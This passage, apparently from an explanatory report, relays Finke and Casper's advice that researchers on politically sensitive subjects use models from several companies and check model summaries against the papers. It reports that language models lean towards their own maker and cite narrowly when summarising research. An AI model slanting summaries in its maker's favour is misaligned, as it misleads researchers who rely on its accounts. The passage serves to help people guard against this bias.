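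Finke and Casper suggest that researchers working on politically sensitive subjects use models from more than one company, or use no models at all. Adding a second company's model helps more with a model's bias towards its maker than with narrow citation, because models from different companies share many preferences about papers but are not biased towards the same company. When a model summarises a paper that criticises the model's maker, the researcher should also read the findings in the paper itself.
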